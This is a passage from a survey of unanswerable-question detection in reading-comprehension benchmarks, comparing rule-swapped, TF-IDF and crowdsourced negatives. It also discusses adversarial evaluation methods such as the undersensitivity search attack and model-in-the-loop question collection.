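Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the three-way comparison with pre-trained encoders or large language models. Later researchers cite the 2018 result instead. Zhu and colleagues called rule-based items "much easier to detect", and Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, described them as less diverse and less effective than crowdsourced ones. Neither tested models on a rule-based set. It is therefore unknown whether the 22-point gap would persist with RoBERTa or a current language model. The gap would almost certainly be smaller, because a model that scores 88.8 on crowdsourced questions can score at most 11.2 points higher on easier ones.

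The closest study, *AGent* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023), covers unanswerable questions made by TF-IDF matching and by crowdworkers. It paired each SQuAD 1.1 question with the ten most similar paragraphs other than its own, producing about 975,000 candidates. It kept those that at least two of six encoders misclassified as answerable, then used the encoders' confidence scores to remove questions that probably did have answers. About 50,000 questions remained. Experts checked 100 of them and found that 6% had answers.

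They then trained the same six types of encoder, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on one kind of negative at a time. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that learns to fill in whole phrases. Unlike Rajpurkar and colleagues, Tran and colleagues reported answerable and unanswerable questions separately. These are averages over the six encoders:

| Negatives used in training | F1 on answerable questions | Crowdsourced negatives detected | Filtered TF-IDF negatives detected |
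|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | 84.6 | 79.2% | 49.4% |
| Filtered TF-IDF | 87.0 | 29.6% | 81.4% |

When training and test negatives were of the same kind, the encoders detected crowdsourced and TF-IDF negatives about equally often. If answerable and unanswerable questions had equal weight, the overall scores would be 81.9 and 84.2 respectively, a gap of 2.3 points compared with 15.4 in 2018. However, the study used both better encoders, which had more or less caught up on crowdsourced questions, and a filter that removed the easy TF-IDF pairs, so the table cannot show how much each change narrowed the gap.

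Models detected far fewer unanswerable questions when the kind differed from their training data. Encoders that had learned to reject filtered TF-IDF negatives, which are paragraphs chosen to look relevant, still missed about 70% of crowdsourced unanswerable questions. Adversarial training on distractors also generalizes poorly to examples unlike those used in training. No comparable figures exist for models trained only on rule-based negatives.

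Two other studies used swapped questions as extra training data and tested only on crowdsourced ones. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT-base with additional negatives, then trained it again on SQuAD 2.0 alone. Its F1 rose from 77.4 to 77.8 with TF-IDF negatives, to 78.5 with rule-based ones, and to 79.3 with negatives written by a neural network trained on the crowdworkers' edits. Gautam and colleagues' entity swaps raised BERT-large from 81.2 to 83.6, but neither entity nor antonym swaps made a significant difference to RoBERTa-large. So even if swapped questions are easy to detect, training on them can still improve a weaker model's performance on harder, crowdsourced ones.

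The nearest experiment with large language models compares crowdsourced negatives (unanswerable questions) with a kind cruder than rule-based swaps. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. Some were trained on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 negatives and others on the same questions with the passage deleted. During development, classifiers separated answerable questions from those with deleted passages almost perfectly. On new crowdsourced questions with their passages intact, the classifiers trained on deleted passages did worse than those trained on ordinary negatives. For Qwen2.5-7B, they ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 92.3% of the time, compared with 94.7% for classifiers trained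 on ordinary negatives. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 90.4% and 93.4%.

Machine-made unanswerable questions are not always easy for language models to detect, though. In *I Could've Asked That* (2024), models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often detected newly generated unanswerable questions less reliably than those in existing datasets.

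## Why rule-swapped questions are easier to detect

The 2018 comparison found a 22-point gap between rule-based and crowdsourced negatives but did not isolate its cause. The two kinds of question differ in the variety of edits, the source of the new words, how much sense the edited question makes and how regular the edits are. Rajpurkar and colleagues stressed the lack of variety, calling the rule-based questions "not very diverse". No published experiment seems to have varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

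A SQuAD paragraph says that in January 1880 two of Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money so that he could leave Gospić and study in Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" Jia and Liang's published distractor for this question replaces "Tesla" with "Tadakatsu" and 1880 with 1881, so their rule must have changed the question to something like "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?" The paragraph does not answer that, so a model should abstain.

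### The range of edits

The rules swap entities, numbers and antonyms. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 random unanswerable questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, 41 relied on changes of this kind:

| Type | Share | What the paragraph says | What the crowdworker asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, number or date swap | 21% | A figure for sea level rise comes from a Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
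| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
| Negation | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | The broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
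| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle, then returned and held the city | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
| Other neutral | 24% | Researchers concluded that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable | 7% | The paragraph contains the answer | (a labelling error) |

Gautam and colleagues' paper includes a possible example of the last type. The paragraph says that Bermuda's only native mammals are five species of bats, and a crowdworker asked, "What is one of five indigenous mammals of Bermuda?" A reader could reasonably answer "bats".

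Swaps cannot produce most of the other types. The Tesla paragraph also says that he attended lectures as an auditor and received no grades. A crowdworker could ask what grade he got in Greek, but swapping a name, number or antonym in the original question could not produce that question.

If this narrow range explained the gap, models should do well on crowdsourced questions that use swaps and badly on the rest. *SQuAD2-CR* (Lee, Hwang and Cho, 2020) provides data to check this. Three annotators labelled 16,403 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by cause, and the paper reports how often four models detected each type. Read+Verifier is an older system that uses a second network to check a proposed answer, and the ALBERT model is the largest version of ALBERT.

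| Cause | Labelled development questions | DocQA with ELMo | Read+Verifier | BERT-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 1,122 | 58.5% | 49.2% | 72.5% | 88.2% |
| Number swap | 254 | 59.4% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Antonym | 593 | 65.1% | 68.0% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Negation | 506 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Mutual exclusion | 256 | 62.9% | 62.1% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 375 | 61.6% | 48.0% | 71.7% | 83.2% |

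The DocQA with ELMo column is the most useful, because this model was also in the 2018 comparison and its overall scores here are identical. Weighted by the number of questions, it detected about 61% of questions of the three types that the rules can produce and 76% of those of other types. The difference is due to negation. With negation excluded, the model detected 62% of questions of the other types, and the remaining three models did about 3 to 5 points better on swaps than on the rest. So the types that the rules leave out, which include negation, the easiest type, are not the main reason crowdsourced questions are hard.

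DocQA with ELMo detected about 66% of all the labelled development questions, compared with an estimated minimum of 93% of rule-based negatives. It detected only 58.5% of crowdsourced entity swaps, so the same kind of edit was evidently much harder to detect when a person made it.

Crowdsourced training data also gives a model plenty of practice on entity swaps, so the extra practice that comes from a narrow range of edits may not explain much of the difference. Entity swaps make up 43.8% of the labelled training questions, or about 19,000 in the full training set if the labelled questions are typical. They may not be, since Lee and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, and negation is more common in their development questions than in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample (16% against 9%). But even half that number would be a lot of practice, and the model still missed four in ten entity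 swaps.

### Words from outside the paragraph

Jia and Liang's rule replaces a name or number with its nearest neighbour in GloVe, without checking whether the replacement appears in the passage. "Tadakatsu" and "1881" do not occur in the passage about Tesla. Crowdworkers for SQuAD 2.0, however, were told to ask about the same people, places and things as the passage. A worker could have written "What city did Tesla's uncles move to in 1880?" The passage mentions the uncles and the year, and Prague is a plausible answer. A model that only checks whether the question's names and numbers appear in the passage would reject the Tadakatsu question and accept this one.

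Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They measured the overlap between a question and its passage:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{question words that also appear in the passage}}{\text{words in the question}}$$

The paragraph contains five of the eight words in the original Tesla question ("did", "Tesla", "to", "in" and "1880"), so the overlap is 5/8. The overlap is 3/8 for the rule's version and 6/9 for the question about the uncles. Sen and Saffari trained a BERT-base model on each of five question-answering datasets and ran all five models on every test set. More of the models correctly abstained when an unanswerable question overlapped less with its passage. This is only a correlation, and low-overlap questions may differ from the others in other ways.

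Lee and colleagues, whose labels allow a second check, observed that crowdworkers usually replaced an entity with another one from the paragraph but replaced a number with a value missing from the paragraph. If words missing from the paragraph make a question easier to detect, number swaps should be easier to detect than entity swaps. They were easier by 31 points for Read+Verifier, 17 for BERT-large and 4 for ALBERT, but by only 1 point for DocQA with ELMo. With 254 number swaps in the sample, that last figure could easily be off by several points. Still, support for the explanation is weakest for DocQA with ELMo, the only one of these models in the original comparison.

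The reason may be how older models represent words. Like the swapping rule, they relied on lists of numbers such as GloVe's, which are nearly the same for neighbouring years. The rule picks a close neighbour, so its replacements should be among the hardest for such a model to tell from the original. These models may therefore have noticed a name missing from the paragraph, such as "Tadakatsu", more easily than a missing year, such as "1881". Lee and colleagues' categories cannot be used to test this, because their entity swaps mostly use names from the passage.

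The number of changes may matter as well. The rule often changes several words, and a model needs to notice only one mismatch.

### Incoherent antonyms

WordNet lists antonyms without regard to the sentence they will appear in, so swapping one in can produce nonsense. The Tesla question avoids this problem because it has no noun or adjective with an obvious antonym. If the rule also covered verbs and replaced "move" with "stay", it would produce "What city did Tesla stay to in 1880?", which a model could reject without reading the paragraph.

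Gautam and colleagues tried to prevent such results. When their program has several antonym versions of a question, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity according to GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a question of $n$ words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

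If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. For "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?", the program chose "When did Beyonce start becoming unpopular?" over "When did Beyonce end becoming popular?" It also skips questions whose answer would probably stay the same after an antonym swap. For example, "How big are ostrich eggs?" and "How small are ostrich eggs?" have the same answer.

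Even so, the team noticed that some of the antonym questions made no sense, and suggested that these might be easier for models to identify. They call this observation anecdotal, and their measurements give it little support. BERT-large scored 82.4 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 after training with the filtered antonym questions and 82.1 with randomly chosen versions, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Training with entity swaps gave a higher score, 83.6, but the program produced about 13,000 more of them. On the English part of TydiQA, another question-answering dataset, antonyms did slightly better than entity swaps.

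All four of Lee and colleagues' models also detected crowdsourced antonyms more often than crowdsourced entity swaps, by 6 to 19 points. Crowdworkers' antonyms are presumably less often absurd than those taken from WordNet, so antonyms may be easier to detect for some other reason. But some crowdsourced antonyms are still incoherent. Lee and colleagues quote a crowdworker who asked, "What Mongolian system did Kublai's government uncompromise with?"

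### One fixed rule

A program that swaps words in the same way throughout a dataset gives a model thousands of examples from which to learn the pattern. Jia and Liang's rule always gives a name or number the same replacement, as long as the software assigns it the same part of speech. If 1880 becomes 1881 in one question, it becomes 1881 in all of them. Seeing 1881 is still only a weak clue that a question was altered, because genuine questions mention 1881 too. Some antonyms would be stronger clues. People presumably ask about the largest of something more often than the smallest, so if a program exchanges the two words, most questions about the smallest in the resulting dataset will be unanswerable. A model could then learn to abstain whenever it sees "smallest".

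This would explain why training on rule-based negatives makes them easy to detect, while training on crowdsourced negatives helps much less. It also fits the distractor results, where a retrained BiDAF model learned where AddSent put its distractors and which fake answers it used. But none of the studies discussed here examined what the 2018 models learned from rule-based questions, so this explanation is an inference.

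A 2019 result from Yang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They generated about 70,000 unanswerable questions with two automatic methods, one of which replaced entities in questions. They added 8,000 of these to the SQuAD 2.0 training data and found that adding more brought no significant improvement. A few thousand examples may be enough for a model to learn most of what a fixed rule can teach. Alternatively, more examples may help with swapped questions but not with the crowdsourced ones in the test.

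### Regularities in crowdsourced questions

Crowdworkers have habits too, and these are better evidence that regular edits are easy to detect. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't", as in "isn't", and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with a third of all training questions. Both terms are therefore annotation artefacts.

The strength of the clue follows from Bayes' rule. For a word $w$,

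$$\frac{P(\text{unanswerable} \mid w)}{P(\text{answerable} \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid \text{unanswerable})}{P(w \mid \text{answerable})} \times \frac{P(\text{unanswerable})}{P(\text{answerable})}$$

For "n't", the left side is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the last ratio is about 0.5, so the contraction is about 11 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. By the same calculation, "never" is about 16 times as common.

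Sen and Saffari then negated every question in the test sets, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often models still gave the original answer. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never did, with an F1 of 2.0 against the original answers. Models trained on the other four datasets kept between 48% and 94% of their usual scores. In those datasets, fewer than half of the questions with "n't" or "never" were unanswerable. Sen and Saffari concluded that the SQuAD model had learned to associate negation with unanswerable questions rather than learning what negation means. A model that had learned to abstain whenever it saw "n't" would produce this result, but abstaining is also a sensible response to many of these questions, so the test cannot fully separate the two explanations.

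The detection rates support their interpretation. DocQA with ELMo detected 93.7% of crowdsourced negation questions, about the same as the estimated minimum for rule-based negatives and at least 28 points higher than for any other crowdsourced type. So when crowdworkers repeatedly made the same visible change, the model detected their questions about as easily as rule-based ones. Of the four explanations, regularity therefore looks the most promising, though negation is also unusually easy to spot.

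Estimates of how common negation is vary widely. Negation accounted for 32% of the human-written questions that Zhu and colleagues sampled, more than three times its share in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample. Zhu and colleagues paired each unanswerable question with a similarly worded answerable one that had the same span as its answer, and the two questions differed by about 3.5 edits on average. This pairing probably explains much of the difference between the samples, because a question made by inserting "not" stays close to its original.

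#### What the question alone gives away

If artefacts were widespread, a model could identify many unanswerable questions without seeing the passage. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, tested this with a BERT classifier that read only the question. For comparison, they used two datasets of questions from people who did not know the answer. Natural Questions contains Google searches, and TyDi QA contains questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote. The figures are percentages of questions that each method correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable:

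| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner label | 50.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Question only | 63.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Question and passage | 94.1 | 82.5 | 79.4 |

Asai and Choi found the 63.0% surprisingly low and suggested that crowdworkers had worded their unanswerable questions much like answerable ones. But the accuracy of guessing differs between datasets, and the question alone improved on it by 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA. The wording of the crowdsourced questions therefore revealed about as much about whether they were answerable as the wording of naturally occurring ones did.

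The clues can differ in kind. Asai and Choi examined 50 Natural Questions items that the classifier and a full question-answering model both got right. In 32% of them, the question was too vague or not a valid question. Such questions occur in real searches because people type fragments into search engines, whereas the link between "never" and abstaining comes from how crowdworkers did their task.

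Artefacts in the question therefore explain only a small part of how well models do on SQuAD 2.0. Adding the passage raised accuracy by 31 points, so most of the useful information lies in how the question relates to the passage. A model could still use that information without reading carefully, for example by checking word overlap. Running the same experiment on rule-based negatives would help settle whether incoherent wording makes them easy to detect, but Asai and Choi did not include any.

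Sen and Saffari also tried the opposite, deleting the question and leaving the passage. Their SQuAD 2.0 model still scored 49.5 F1, which they presented as a sign that it didn't need the question. But a model that always abstains scores 50.1, so theirs may have abstained on nearly every example.

#### Questions that people would ask

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, looked at how crowdsourced questions differ from those that arise in conversation. In QuAC, one crowdworker asks another about a Wikipedia text that only the second can see. Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions for 50 passages from each dataset, 230 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 73 from QuAC:

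| Type | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical combination of entities, or invented ones | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Asks about something that the passage only mentions | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Information that the passage could have included but did not | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Asks for the opposite of what the passage says | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

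SQuAD 2.0 had the widest variety of unanswerable questions, which agrees with Rajpurkar and colleagues' description. But more than a fifth of them were questions that no passage could answer. One example asks what "infinite hierarchy" implies that a problem is "NQ-complete", a term that resembles the real term "NP-complete". Yatskar thought some of the questions were unlikely to come from anyone who had not already seen the passage.

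Some rule-swapped questions may also be hard for reasons unrelated to reading. In Lee and colleagues' example of an entity swap, a passage about the USGS, the United States Geological Survey, is paired with the question "What did the UGSS release?" Many people would assume this was a typo and answer the question. A model that does the same is marked wrong, even though its answer is more helpful than calling the question unanswerable. If many items are like this, part of the gap between rule-based and crowdsourced negatives reflects strict labels rather than demanding questions.

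### Better swaps

If a program's word choices make its questions easy to detect, better choices should make them harder to detect. Gautam and colleagues' program filters antonyms and replaces a name only with another of the same type from the passage. In "How old was Beyoncé when she met LaTavia Roberson?", it replaced Roberson with Kelly Rowland, who also appears in the passage.

The restriction limits how often the program can make a swap. The Tesla paragraph names no other person and gives no other date, so the program has nothing of the same type to replace "Tesla" or "1880" with. A crowdworker could still use the uncles, whom the passage mentions but does not name.

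Three people rated questions from this program, from two more complicated generators and from the SQuAD 2.0 crowdworkers. The two generators were Zhu and colleagues' network and CRQDA, which rewrites questions with a model of several hundred million parameters. The last column shows BERT-large's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 after training with each set of extra questions. Its F1 without extra questions was 81.2.

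| Source | Unanswerable (0 to 1) | Related to passage (0 to 1) | Readable (1 to 3) | BERT-large F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 | 81.0 |
| CRQDA | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 82.0 |
| Gautam and colleagues' swaps | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 | 82.4 (antonyms), 83.6 (entities) |
| Crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 | – |

The program has fewer than 150 lines, yet its questions came close to the crowdworkers' on all three ratings. Similar ratings do not make the program's questions hard to detect, and Gautam and colleagues did not test any model on them.

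#### Training value and test difficulty

How much a set of questions helps in training is a different matter from how difficult it is as a test. Let $C$ be the crowdsourced data and $R$ a set of swapped questions. The value of $R$ in training is the improvement it brings on crowdsourced questions:

$$\text{value} = F_1(\text{trained on } C + R,\ \text{tested on } C) - F_1(\text{trained on } C,\ \text{tested on } C)$$

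The difficulty of $R$ as a test, in the sense of the 2018 comparison, is the share of its questions that a model misses after training on others of the same kind:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \text{detection rate}(\text{trained on } R,\ \text{tested on } R)$$

Swapped questions can be useful for training even if they are an easy test. If a model often ignores names, training on a few thousand swapped questions may teach it to compare the names in a question with those in the passage. It will then detect nearly all swapped questions, but comparing names can also help it with some crowdsourced ones. This may be how Jia and Liang's rule improved BERT-base in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

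Gautam and colleagues describe CRQDA's questions as gibberish, and a reader could reject many of them without looking at the passage, but training on them still raised BERT-large's score by 0.8 points. By contrast, a question wrongly labelled unanswerable can seem difficult in a test, because a careful model will answer it and be marked wrong, but training on it teaches the model to abstain when it should answer. This may be why the questions from Zhu and colleagues' network, 44% of which the raters judged answerable, did not help here. Zhu and colleagues had reported a gain of 1.7 points for BERT-large, but they finished with a round of training on SQuAD 2.0 alone, which may have partly corrected the effect of the mislabelled questions.

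The model's strength also matters. Entity swaps did not help RoBERTa-large, perhaps because it already performed at human level and had little left to learn from them. This result does not show whether the model could easily detect swapped questions.

Every method raised BERT-large's performance on unanswerable questions but lowered it on answerable ones, so even the gain is ambiguous. Gautam and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to abstain too readily, partly because some of the added questions had answers. They found that 5,000 entity swaps greatly improved performance on unanswerable questions with little loss on answerable ones.

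Some indirect evidence suggests that taking names from the passage makes better training questions. BERT-base gained 3.0 points with Gautam and colleagues' entity swaps, compared with 1.1 points with Jia and Liang's rule in Zhu and colleagues' study. Gautam's and Zhu's teams used different training procedures, and Jia and Liang's rule also swaps antonyms, so the source of the names is only one possible reason for the difference.

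#### Machine-written questions that are valid but easier

Language models can write questions and edits without a fixed swapping rule, but the results may still be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading-comprehension datasets. CondaQA tests the implications of negated statements, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both include sets of slightly altered items, so a model must detect what has changed.

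The first prompts, based on the original instructions for crowdworkers, produced few valid questions. After several rounds of revision and automatic filtering, 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines. Researchers who compared the model's edits with people's generally preferred the model's because they followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues thought this was because the model's edits were simple.

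The human-written edits were still harder for the language models tested, and the two versions ranked the models differently. The difference was clearest when a model had to answer every item in a set of related edits correctly. These items are not unanswerable questions made by swaps, so the result cannot directly explain the 2018 gap, but it suggests that fixing awkward wording and invalid items would not be enough to close it.

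## Items chosen because a model fails them

Rajpurkar and colleagues' program made its rule-based questions without first testing them on a model. The same kind of edit can produce a much harder question if a program tries many swaps and keeps one that makes a model answer wrongly. AddSent does this on a small scale when it keeps the approved sentence that most harms the model's answer. People can also do it by trying questions on a model until it gets one wrong.

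### The undersensitivity attack

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used a program to search for swaps that change a question's meaning but not the model's answer. One SQuAD passage reports that Spanish settlers attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave "San Mateo" a probability of 0.98. Replacing "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" raised the probability to 0.99, although the model could have abstained.

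Before the search, software collects names and other words from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training set. It sorts the names by type (about 5,100 for each) and the words by part of speech (about 2,300 for each). The program then works on one question at a time:

1. Replace one name with others of the same type, drawn at random up to a limit $\eta$. In a second version of the attack, replace a word with others of the same part of speech.
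2. Run the model on every altered question and note the probability it gives to its original answer.
3. Stop if any altered question raises that probability.
4. Otherwise, keep the five altered questions with the highest probabilities and swap again, for up to $\rho$ rounds.

If $\hat a$ is the model's answer to the original question $q$ about paragraph $p$, an altered question $q'$ succeeds when

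$$P(\hat a \mid p, q') > P(\hat a \mid p, q)$$

This is a strict test, because a model that keeps its answer with slightly less confidence counts as having resisted the attack. The search needs the model's probabilities but no access to its internals, and it runs the model at most $5\rho\eta$ times per question, or 7,680 times with $\rho = 6$ and $\eta = 256$. Welbl and colleagues excluded questions on which the model had abstained from the start.

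In the smallest search, with 32 candidates and a single round, name swaps succeeded on 34% of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions and part-of-speech swaps on more than 60%. Larger searches raised these figures to 54.7% and 95%. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, name swaps succeeded against BERT-base on up to 37.3% of questions. The smallest name-swap search succeeded on 70% of questions against a model trained on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, compared with 34% against the SQuAD 2.0 model. Training on crowdsourced unanswerable questions therefore seems to have reduced the vulnerability without eliminating it.

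The model's average probability for the original answer was lower on questions that the search could attack (72.9%) than on the others (83.8%). Part of this difference may come from the success criterion, since a lower starting probability is easier to exceed.

#### Checking the altered questions

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each kind to see how many were valid:

| Altered question | Name swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
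|---|---|---|
| Valid: unanswerable, or needs a different answer | 84% | 51% |
| Incoherent | 5% | 24% |
| Syntax error | 6% | 10% |
| Same correct answer as before | 5% | 15% |

The two methods did about equally well once invalid questions are excluded. Name swaps produced a valid attack on roughly 46% of questions (84% of 54.7%), and part-of-speech swaps did so on roughly 48%.

A swapped question can count as valid even if it makes no sense. One asks which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited, a name that replaced "Australia" in the original. The swap raised the probability of "Melbourne" from 0.63 to 0.75. Odd wording may make swapped questions easier to detect on average, but it does not guarantee that a model will reject them.

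### Typical swaps and worst swaps

These success rates need not conflict with the 2018 comparison, in which DocQA with ELMo detected an estimated 93% or more of rule-based negatives, because that estimate is for one swapped question at a time, whereas the search needs only one success in many tries. If each random swap independently has a 1.3% chance of fooling a model, the chance that at least one of 32 works is $1 - 0.987^{32}$, or 34%, the rate that Welbl and colleagues observed in their smallest search with name swaps. So a model could resist almost 99% of random swaps and still be open to attack on a third of questions. In practice, some questions are more vulnerable than others. If every swap worked on 34% of questions and none worked on the rest, the attack rate would be the same, but 34% of random swaps would succeed, so the attack rate alone cannot show how well BERT detects a typical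 swap.

Another difference is that the 2018 models had trained on rule-based negatives, while Welbl and colleagues' BERT had trained only on crowdsourced ones. Welbl and colleagues therefore added name-swapped questions, labeled unanswerable, to its training data. They used random swaps in one version and, in the other, searched during training for swaps that succeeded against the current model. The attack rates below come from searches with 32 and 256 candidates per step, and the "new names" column uses names that did not appear in the training swaps.

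| Added to training | Attack rate, 32 | Attack rate, 256 | 256, new names | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Random swaps | 4.5% | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Searched swaps | 11.0% | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 |

Training on random swaps protected the model better than training on searched swaps, and the protection carried over to new names, so the model had not just memorized a list. Welbl and colleagues suspected that the searched swaps led the model to overfit. But the model trained on random swaps also lost almost 5 points on answerable questions. A model that abstains more readily will look more robust on this test, which may explain part of that model's advantage.

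As in the 2018 finding, models get much better at detecting swapped questions after training on them, but the largest search still succeeded on nearly a fifth of questions. Rule-made questions are easy to detect when nobody has selected them to fool the model and the model has trained on similar ones. The filtered TF-IDF pairs in *AGent* were about as hard as crowdsourced questions, which also suggests that selection matters.

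Training on random name swaps also helped with other tests. BERT-large's F1 under AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3, though the added data contained no distractor sentences. BERT-base was trained on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, then tested on passages with several. Adding swapped questions to its training data raised its F1 from 58.2 to 65.6 on dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 on numbers. Both results suggest that the models relied more on the rest of the question.

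RoBERTa was less vulnerable than BERT, with an attack rate of 34.5% in the largest search. The search also succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of the questions where it succeeded against RoBERTa, but the exact wording that worked on RoBERTa worked on BERT in only 17.5% of cases.

### Questions that people write to beat a model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used crowdworkers in place of the search program. A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question. If its answer had an F1 above 40% against the worker's, the worker had to try again. This threshold prevents a worker from succeeding just because the two answers differ slightly in wording, such as "New York" and "New York City". Each question had to have an answer in the passage, unlike the swapped questions above.

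This way of collecting questions is called having a model in the loop. The team used it separately with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD 1.1, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Together, the 36,000 questions form AdversarialQA. Workers received $2.00 for up to five questions that the model answered incorrectly, which took them 9 to 12 minutes on average.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | Attempts won by workers | Longest phrase shared with passage | Human F1 |
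|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SQuAD 1.1) | – | – | 3.0 words | – |
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 2.2 words | 78.5 |
| BERT-large | 90.3 | 47.1% | 2.1 words | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6 | 44.0% | 2.0 words | 73.7 |

The questions repeated less of the passage than SQuAD's did. This may be partly because workers saw an instruction in the interface to avoid words from the paragraph. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Workers also wrote fewer questions with dates, names or numbers as answers, presumably because the models were good at finding those.

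Human scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger, which could mean that the questions were harder or that more of them were faulty. A model that reads correctly will usually fail a question that has the wrong answer highlighted, so choosing questions that a model fails favors faulty ones as well as hard ones. Bartolo and colleagues gave each development and test question to three more people and discarded it if none of them matched the original answer. This removed 12.0% of the questions written against BiDAF, 14.6% of those written against BERT and 17.4% of those written against RoBERTa.

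The share of rejected questions may have increased because genuine wins became rarer, while workers kept writing faulty questions at a steady rate. Multiplying each share by the workers' success rate gives the rejected questions as a share of all attempts, which is 7.2%, 6.9% and 7.6%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because some of the rejected questions may have been valid but too hard for the three people.

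#### Retraining the same model

The model in the loop scores 0 exact match (EM) by design, because the questions were selected for its failure on them. To test how much this failure depended on the particular training run, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On the development questions, average EM rose from 0 to 19.7 for BERT, 15.7 for RoBERTa and 10.7 for BiDAF.

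About a fifth of the questions that the original BERT got wrong depended on chance variation in its training run. A typical retrained BERT still fails the other four-fifths, which is evidence of a lasting weakness, apart from any faulty questions that the checks missed. A new model that scores 20 on such a set, where the original BERT scored 0, may therefore be no better than BERT. Bartolo and colleagues suggested testing questions against several models at once as they are written, so that a question could not be selected for exploiting the quirks of one copy.

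#### Transfer between the sets

The team then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on all of them. These are the F1 scores:

| Trained on | SQuAD 1.1 | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Questions against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Questions against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
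| Questions against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, prepared it for the hardest set almost as well as training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Training on the BiDAF questions also lowered its SQuAD score by less than 3 points. The drop was larger when the questions were written against a stronger model, which suggests that workers had to write more unusual questions to fool stronger models.

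Adversarial examples can fix a weakness only if the model can learn what they require, and BiDAF gained nothing from training on them. It scored 11.6 on the questions written against it after training on that set, and 15.7 after training on SQuAD questions instead.

### Quirks and ageing

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that choosing items because a model fails them guarantees poor scores for current models but obscures the abilities a benchmark should measure. If workers mostly find one model's quirks, its low score exaggerates its weakness compared with other models, and the test set loses its value when a better model arrives.

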